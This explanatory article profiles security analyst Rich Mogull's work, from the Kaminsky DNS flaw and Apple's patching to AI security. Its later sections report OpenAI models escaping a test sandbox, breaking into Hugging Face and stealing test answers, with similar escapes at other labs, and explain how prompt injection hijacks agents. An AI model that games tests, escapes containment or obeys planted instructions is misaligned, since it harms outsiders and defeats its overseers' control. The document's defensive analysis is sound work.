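When you type in a name, your computer usually asks a DNS server at your internet provider or your employer. If that server doesn't know the address, it asks other servers and then stores the answer. Kaminsky's attack exploits this in three steps:

1. The attacker makes the server look up a name.
2. Before the real answer arrives, the attacker sends a flood of fake ones. A fake has to arrive at the right port, a number that the server uses to match answers to questions, but many servers chose their ports in a predictable order.
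3. If one fake gets in first, the server stores the false address and hands it to everyone who asks.

A victim who types the right name then arrives at the attacker's site, and the address bar still shows that name. For secure sites, the browser should at least warn that the certificate isn't valid. The fix was to have servers choose their ports at random, so that a forged answer is much less likely to succeed. This didn't remove the underlying weakness, and the article called for DNSSEC, which uses cryptography to prove that an answer comes from the real owner of the name.

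The vendors picked this fix partly because it didn't reveal the exact flaw. This secrecy differed from Oracle's, which Mogull had criticized two years earlier, because Oracle withheld details from its customers indefinitely, whereas Kaminsky planned to explain everything at Black Hat on 6 August and only wanted to give people time to install the fix. The details stayed secret for 13 days, until another researcher accidentally published a draft blog post containing them. By 24 July, anyone could carry out the attack in a couple of minutes with Metasploit, a popular tool for testing security.

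Mogull and Fleishman published their article that day. Apple still hadn't released a fix, although BIND, the DNS software it used, had been among the first to get one. They called this Apple's biggest security stumble. They acknowledged that the company was busy launching the iPhone 3G and the App Store, but didn't accept that as an excuse. They wrote that people who ran DNS on Apple's server system should switch to something else at once, but that ordinary Mac users had no need to panic. Mogull also told Computerworld, in *Security experts knock Apple for not patching DNS bug*, that Apple was "not sending a real good message".

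Apple released its fix 24 days after the other vendors. Fleishman and Adam Engst then reported in TidBITS that Apple had known about the flaw since 5 May, and that its copy of the repaired software dated from 25 July, the day after the article. The arrival of working attack code was probably a better reason for Apple to hurry than the complaints from Mogull, Fleishman and other experts. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that desktop Macs with the update still used predictable ports. This was a much smaller problem, because an attacker can't easily make an ordinary Mac look up a name of their choosing.

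Mogull had helped organise the joint release, so he wasn't a neutral judge of the one big company that missed it. His criticism was still fair, because Apple had two months' notice and dozens of other companies met the release date. "Biggest stumble ever" is harder to defend, since neither he nor his colleagues identified a Mac server that attackers had compromised.

### From criticism to praise

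In *Research Revisited*, a Securosis post about Apple, Mogull divided trust into three parts. Intent is how a company means to treat people, capability is whether it can treat them that way, and communication is how it convinces them of both. In the DNS case, Apple had done badly on capability and communication.

By 2014 he was much more positive, at least about privacy. MacDailyNews' *Why Apple really values your privacy* (2014) quotes an article he wrote for Macworld. One of his examples was that Apple destroys the keys to its encryption hardware after setting it up in the data centre, in case an employee is tempted to let someone in or give the keys to a government agency. Another was that a government could force Apple to intercept messages on iMessage, its messaging service, only by making it fundamentally change how the system works. In both examples Apple has limited what it can do,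 so customers can rely less on its intentions.

He applied the same reasoning to AI in July 2024, in *How Apple Intelligence Sets a New Bar for AI Security, Privacy, and Safety*. Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of AI features. An iPhone or Mac handles some requests itself and sends harder ones to Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the server system as extending the security of Apple's devices into the cloud. Mogull said in *On TidBITS* (2024) that he wrote the article by a pool on holiday, for people who knew nothing about AI or security.

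A server normally has to read a request to answer it, so whoever runs the server could read it too. To address this, Apple has the device send only the data that the request needs, and the server erases it afterwards. Mogull explained on Securosis that Apple also publishes measurements of the software its servers should be running, so that a device can check a server against them. If a request reached the wrong hardware, that hardware wouldn't have the keys to decrypt it.

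Mogull had written in that last point that the wrong hardware "wouldn't" read the request, and a reader suggested "couldn't" instead. TidBITS made the change, which was worthwhile because being unable to read a request is a much stronger protection than a promise not to. Other readers disagreed about how clear the article was. One, an artist who had never used ChatGPT, read it to the end on an iPhone and felt "somewhat" reassured. Another, a Mac user since 1985, found it too long and complex and wanted a simple table.

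Mogull's case for the design seems sound, but he made it before people could use Apple Intelligence. He had also judged Leopard before its release, and Apple didn't finish that work. This time devices can check part of Apple's claim themselves, which is an improvement. His forecast about Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was more speculative. According to Santa Cruz Works' *Why Apple is Positioned to Dominate Personal AI*, he thought Siri could resemble the digital assistants of science fiction within a few years, if all went well. Good privacy protection doesn't make such an assistant more likely to work, though it might make people more willing to try it.

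### "Simple doesn't scale"

Mogull also wrote columns for Dark Reading, a news site for security professionals. He returned years later to one of them, *Simple Isn't Simple* (2011). It had bothered him for months that whenever attackers broke into an organisation, many experts said some basic precaution would have stopped them. In a Securosis post about the column, he compared these experts to actors sitting around saying they could have played the part better.

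He replied that "simple doesn't scale, for any given value of the scale". For example, programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. But a small company may not be able to afford the tools that find the weak spots, and even free tools cost money once you pay somebody to learn them. Training takes programmers away from the product that funds their wages, and they will still make mistakes. A multinational can buy every tool, but it has huge numbers of programmers and contractors to keep track of, and a mistake by any one of them can create a weak spot.

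Mogull said he wasn't offering a solution. He wanted people to stop blaming every victim and work on making basic precautions easier to follow. This could excuse companies that really were careless, and he acknowledged that some are. He had thought the column was "the usual analyst BS" and was surprised by how much interest it attracted. One reader put it better, replying that simple things are simple but not easy, and Mogull would probably have agreed.

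Dark Reading marked its 20th anniversary in 2026 by asking five of its former writers to choose a favourite piece and reflect on it (Schneier, 2026, *Cyber Pioneers Ponder Past as Prologue*). Mogull chose "Simple Doesn't Scale" and, according to a summary on daily.dev, applied it to the way AI now floods security teams with automated findings. Katie Moussouris, another of the five, warned that AI was finding flaws faster than people could sort through them. Bruce Schneier wrote that AI had shown a superhuman ability to find and exploit flaws, and that a similar ability to fix them was probably coming.

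The principle fits this situation well. Even before AI made flaws so easy to find, a Securosis post described a very large company whose security team had every kind of scanner and still took a long time to get anything fixed. A team like that gains little from a longer list of flaws. Reliable fixes written by AI would help, but someone would still have to test them and install them on thousands of systems without breaking anything.

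## What does Mogull do at the Cloud Security Alliance, and what does he say about AI?

Mogull announced on 16 September 2025 that he was joining the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) as Chief Analyst, a new role he had helped design. He had worked with the organisation from outside for about 15 years. He started in October, according to *From Cloud to AI* (Martin, 2026), an interview on the CSA's own blog. Since then he has split his time between advising members and writing free research, most of it about AI.

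### The job

CSA members can book confidential "Ask an Analyst" calls with him on topics such as how to build a cloud security team or adopt AI models safely. When he took the job, he was putting together a council of experienced security people to help with this.

The free research appealed to him most. He wrote that he was no longer limited to research that people pay for. That should remove one weakness of the Securosis system, where sponsors could influence which subjects got a paper. But the CSA sells memberships, training and certificates, so its Chief Analyst has some reason to write about problems they would solve. Outsiders also can't check what he tells members in private.

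In March 2026 the CSA announced new tiers of enterprise membership. A member begins with an assessment of its security, works with CSA analysts every month, and gets a yearly report on its progress. The programme lasts three years and ends with the CSA helping the member describe its security to outsiders, including through the CSA's registry. Mogull told Martin that as a consultant he had spent years helping clients apply the CSA's frameworks, and that this didn't scale.

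### The AI Security Maturity Model

Much of the advice to members uses a maturity model that Mogull designed for AI, based on his earlier one for the cloud. The CSA released version 1.0 on 19 May 2026. The model is for companies whose staff started using AI before the security team had worked out how to handle it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) measures a company's security programme. It doesn't tell you whether a particular AI project is secure, or how well the security team uses AI in its own work. It has twelve categories in three groups:

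- foundations, such as who may approve an AI tool and what an AI agent may log in to;
- the security of the AI systems themselves, including their models and data;
- continuing processes, such as checking suppliers and responding to incidents.

Each category has five levels, from no AI-specific security at Level 1 to a largely automated programme at Level 5. Each level above the first has one to three indicators, some of which describe practices no company should be satisfied with. At Level 2, for example, staff may still be comparing records from three sources by hand, which is better than having no records to compare.

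The CSA advises most companies not to aim for Level 5 in most categories, because the last step costs a lot and often reduces risk only a little. It suggests Level 3 or 4 in the first two groups for many large companies, and Level 2 or 3 for small ones. The CSA sells help with moving up the levels, so this advice is unusual as well as sensible.

Martin reported that 60 reviewers from several countries sent more than 600 comments. In *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), Mogull explained that these comments were about the overall structure, and that the indicators had not yet been through public review. He released the indicators anyway because companies needed something to use. So the comments are good evidence that the categories make sense to practitioners, but they provide little evidence about whether the indicators are the right ones.

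The indicators are also only signs of maturity. The CSA chose them because a company that meets one has probably done the other work expected at that level. But a company could target the indicators and skip the other work, perhaps because its board wants a higher score. The CSA hasn't yet offered evidence that companies at higher levels suffer fewer or less serious break-ins, which would be the best test.

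### "Core Collapse"

Mogull's main statement about AI is "Core Collapse", an essay the CSA published on 26 February 2026, which he presents as the third in a series. In "Inflection" (2012), he predicted that security would move towards faster detection and response, more separation between systems, and more automation. In "Tidal Forces" (2017), he described how rented infrastructure, online business software and changes in the security of laptops and other devices were disrupting the old ways of working. "Core Collapse" partly revises the first essay. He now thinks that detection and response can't get fast enough, and he emphasizes separation more.

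The title refers to the death of a large star. The star's core fuses lighter elements until it is iron, which gives off no energy when it fuses. The core then collapses in less than a second, the outer layers blow away, and a small, very dense object remains. Mogull expects much of today's security practice to collapse too, leaving a few old principles.

Mogull's argument starts from the different problems that attackers and defenders have to solve. An attacker chooses the target, and might look for a single flaw across the whole internet or try every route into one company. Both are searches within limits, which AI is very good at. It makes unskilled attackers more capable and lets skilled ones attempt more. A defender has to protect every system against every attacker, indefinitely. Even if AI helped both sides equally, a defender would need enough of it to cover every system, while an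 attacker would need only enough to cover the chosen target.

This imbalance is much older than AI, so it can't explain a collapse by itself. The new part of the argument is speed. Suppose an attacker and a company both use AI and discover the same flaw at the same moment. The attacker's AI writes a program that exploits the flaw, and other agents start using it straight away. The company's AI may write a fix just as quickly, but someone has to test it, make sure it doesn't take the website down, and install it on every affected machine. If the flaw is in a product the company bought, the company has to wait for the vendor to fix it. Patching therefore falls behind, and so do tools that recognise only attacks somebody has seen before.

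Companies also create new weaknesses by using AI themselves. An AI agent is a model that is given tools and permissions and works towards a goal over many steps. In an attack called prompt injection, attackers can plant text where the agent will read it, so that it follows their instructions. This works because a language model takes in its instructions and its data through the same channel, as Mogull and Snyder discuss in *Rich Mogull of Cloud Security Alliance*. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in an email that the agent is supposed to summarise, and the agent can then do anything its permissions allow.

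#### More barriers, and bigger providers

Mogull recommends adding security boundaries, such as separate networks or accounts, that an attacker has to cross to get further. He also wants fixed limits around AI agents, so that an agent that follows a planted instruction can't do much damage. None of these measures is new, which he considers an advantage because companies can start now.

If an attack gets past any one barrier half the time, it has a one in eight chance of getting past three that fail independently. But a stolen administrator's login might open all three, and Mogull acknowledges that the services companies use to manage logins are hard to defend and already a common target.

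He discussed the essay in April 2026 in Techstrong TV's *The Cyber Core Collapse*, where one of the hosts objected that AI would also let attackers hit each barrier faster. This is a good objection, because one chance in eight isn't much protection against a program that can try thousands of times. Barriers like these also need alarms, so that a failed attempt reveals the attacker. The essay recommends some, including fake login details planted as bait, but only in one sentence.

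Many organisations can't afford any of this. Mogull borrows Wendy Nather's term "security poverty line" for the level below which an organisation lacks the money, skills and influence to protect itself. He gives school systems, regional hospitals and local credit unions as examples, and according to Securosis, he prepared a talk on schools and similar organisations for the 2026 RSA Conference, a large security event. He thinks they'll have to move their applications, as well as their security, to large providers that can defend them. His colleague Chris Farris wrote on the Securosis blog in March that thousands of companies, maybe millions, were about to suffer break-ins and go out of business. Neither gives figures to support his prediction.

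Mogull sees no alternative to moving to large providers, but he admits that if thousands of hospitals depend on the same few companies, one successful attack or failure can affect them all.

#### Does AI favour attackers?

Bruce Schneier thinks AI will probably become as good at fixing flaws as it is at finding them. If he is right, AI could help defenders a great deal, since they can check their own software before anyone else sees it.

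Mogull accepts part of this. On Techstrong TV he said that for new software things would "balance out", because the same kind of AI that attackers use can check code as programmers write it. He worries more about old code, because large companies have enormous amounts of it and even a perfect fix takes time to install. So he and Schneier may disagree less about AI than about how quickly companies can change the systems they already run. "Core Collapse" is persuasive about the next few years, but less persuasive about a permanent advantage for attackers.

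Recent events supported Mogull's argument in that conversation. Anthropic had just described Mythos, a model extremely good at finding security flaws, and had given around 40 organisations early access so they could fix important software first. He thought this would help with the most widely used software but leave big companies' own code exposed. The same month, Evron, Mogull and Lee wrote a briefing for security chiefs. Its first recommendation was to point AI agents at their own code that week, according to MEA Tech Watch's *SANS Institute, Cloud Security Alliance, unprompted and OWASP GenAI Security Project Release* (2026). It also recommended that companies set up a permanent team within a year to keep looking for flaws. Mogull evidently still thinks finding and fixing flaws is worthwhile, even if companies can't rely on it as much as they used to.

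Security specialists Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos were just as worried. They told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. By August some research was available, and THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already knew. This fits Mogull's view, because he had expected AI to find more flaws of known kinds, and existing defences should still work against familiar methods.

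In November the FBI warned that attackers were using ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing security, against organisations around the world, including banks, hospitals and energy companies. The attacks had been going on since at least August, as gHale (2026) reports in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*. The tool automates several stages of a break-in, from looking for a way in to taking the data. In February, Mogull had predicted this kind of attack. gHale's report doesn't cover how often the attacks succeed or whether faster patching would have stopped them.

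He had also told Techstrong TV that the industry would be in serious trouble if a freely downloadable model matched Mythos within six months, before companies were ready, and banks, power plants, schools and hospitals went down on a large scale. gHale describes the ARTEX campaigns as break-ins at many organisations, which is bad but much less severe than that.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

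On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to test how good the models were at hacking. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, but they escaped from their isolated test environment, reached Hugging Face over the internet and took answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

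Mogull responded the same day with *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (2026). He called the incident "a textbook alignment failure", meaning that the models pursued a goal in a way their makers didn't want. He saw no malice in it, since the models had a test to pass and stealing the answers was an effective way to pass it. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. He added that the UK's AI Security Institute had just found similar behaviour in every leading model it tested for hacking ability (five, according to the Cloud Security Alliance).

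His title goes a little too far. OpenAI asked the models to solve the test, but it also put them in an isolated environment, and a person in that position would know that breaking out and stealing from another company wasn't part of the exercise. "Exactly what we asked" is true only if you ignore what the request took for granted. Mogull also claimed that more competent models behave this way more. That's plausible, since a more capable model can find more ways to cheat, but the fact that all five models cheated doesn't show that the better ones cheat more.

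Mogull thought most of the lessons for security teams were old ones, such as strict limits on outgoing connections and real separation between networks. The new lesson was to treat their own AI systems as possible attackers on the inside, and to watch the whole sequence of an agent's actions. He wrote that a system that approves actions one at a time would have allowed every step. This seems overstated, because a short list of actions needed for the test wouldn't have included entering another company's database.

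Mogull compared tests like this to dual-use research in biology, which can produce both cures and weapons. People who test ordinary software assume that a failure will stay inside the test, while those who run laboratories with dangerous organisms plan their buildings, procedures and oversight around the possibility that something may get out. He suggested that the most capable models might need to be completely disconnected from outside networks and given copies of real systems to practise on.

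By 17 August Anthropic and Meta had disclosed escapes of their own. In *Downwind of the Labs* (2026), Mogull drew on his training for accidents with hazardous materials, which had taught him to park uphill and upwind and to work out where the cloud is going before treating anyone. This time he compared the escapes to industrial accidents, because they harmed people outside the labs. When an Amazon data centre fails, the customers who suffer at least chose Amazon. The faulty CrowdStrike update that stopped about 8.5 million computers directly affected only those that ran CrowdStrike's product. Hugging Face, however, had no agreement with OpenAI about the test.

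As far as he could tell, these were the first important cases of a computing accident directly harming an organisation with no relationship to the company responsible. Whether they were the first depends on what counts. The Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that spread out of control, disrupted thousands of strangers' computers, though no company was behind it.

The industrial comparison is probably more useful for ordinary companies. Few run anything that needs the precautions of a biology laboratory, but many now have agents that could, for example, delete a supplier's data by mistake. Mogull advised companies to isolate agents as if they were hostile, keep records the agents don't control, have a way to switch them off that doesn't depend on their cooperation, and plan for accidents that harm other people.

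### From insurance to regulation

These incidents changed what Mogull said about regulation. In "Core Collapse," he didn't expect the rules to change soon and thought insurance and the market would have to deal with the risks of relying on a few large providers. On Techstrong TV in April, he described himself as historically very pro-government but doubted the United States could respond effectively before a major collapse. He expected governments to regulate AI eventually, mostly because of its effects on jobs and society.

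In July he wrote that research that could hurt people who never agreed to it needs containment, oversight and "eventual regulation". He wasn't convinced by proposals for independent review of models before release, but he wanted the industry to help write sane rules before a worse incident forced bad ones on it. In August he said that either the industry would regulate itself or governments would do it "with a sledgehammer instead of a screwdriver", and that further incidents would make this more likely.

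Within six months, he went from expecting little regulation to treating it as a real prospect, and his main reason for it shifted from concern about jobs to concern about harm to outsiders. He still seems to prefer that the industry act first, though his own comparison to chemical plants arguably supports a stronger conclusion. He says society regulates chemical plants because the harm spreads to people who have no contract with them, and those people can't protect themselves by trusting the plants' own audits.

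The CSA would benefit if companies chose voluntary controls, because it produces them. The July post recommends the CSA's AI Safety Initiative, its Catastrophic Risk Annex, its catalogue of AI controls and its assurance programme, STAR for AI. The August post ends by promoting the CSAI Foundation, the CSA's non-profit arm for AI. Mogull may well be right that such controls are useful, and he admitted in July that neither he nor the CSA had a clean answer. But the posts are partly advertisements for the CSA's own work, which is a reason to read their recommendations with caution.

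### Rules that always hold

Mogull's most practical work on AI since then has been with Farris, for Securosis. Their series on AI invariants began on 30 July and develops an idea that Farris and Septon (2026) set out in *AI Security Invariants* in March. A security invariant is a rule that always holds, even for the company's founder. If somebody needs an exception, you redesign the rule so that their work complies with it.

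*AI Invariants Part 1* (Chris and Rich, 2026) gives an example from the cloud. A company wants to keep control of its network addresses, so it decides that only the network team can create private networks. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator can write a policy that refuses requests from anyone else. The policy works even if a developer forgets the rule or tries to ignore it.

AI makes this harder because a model can respond differently to the same input, so you can't be certain it will follow an instruction never to delete customer data. Farris and Mogull rule out using the model to enforce an invariant. They also reject the smaller models that many providers use to screen requests and answers, because those can make the same kind of mistake. Instead they put the rule in the harness, the ordinary software that passes requests to the model and carries out its actions. If the harness gives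 an agent no way to delete customer data, the agent can't delete it, even if an attacker manipulates it into trying.

Randomness is only part of the problem, though they put most of the blame on it. It comes mainly from the step that picks each next word, and an operator can reduce it. A model that always gave the same answer to the same text would still be unsafe as a guard, because nobody can test every text an attacker might write.

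The approach is sound, but "always" is a strong word for a rule that depends on software. OpenAI's isolated test environment was also supposed to hold no matter what the models did. An invariant is only as reliable as the code that enforces it and the person who set it up, so companies with valuable systems will still want several barriers.

Part 2 of the series covers how companies use AI and where the threats are. Rich and Chris published Parts 3 and 4 together on 3 October 2026. These parts, Mogull's latest signed work, cover where a company can enforce rules, and they begin to set out rules for AI itself. The CSA has published a good deal on related subjects since August, including a paper on ARTEX on 25 November, but its *CSA Research Publications* lists these without authors, so it isn't clear whether he worked on any of them.
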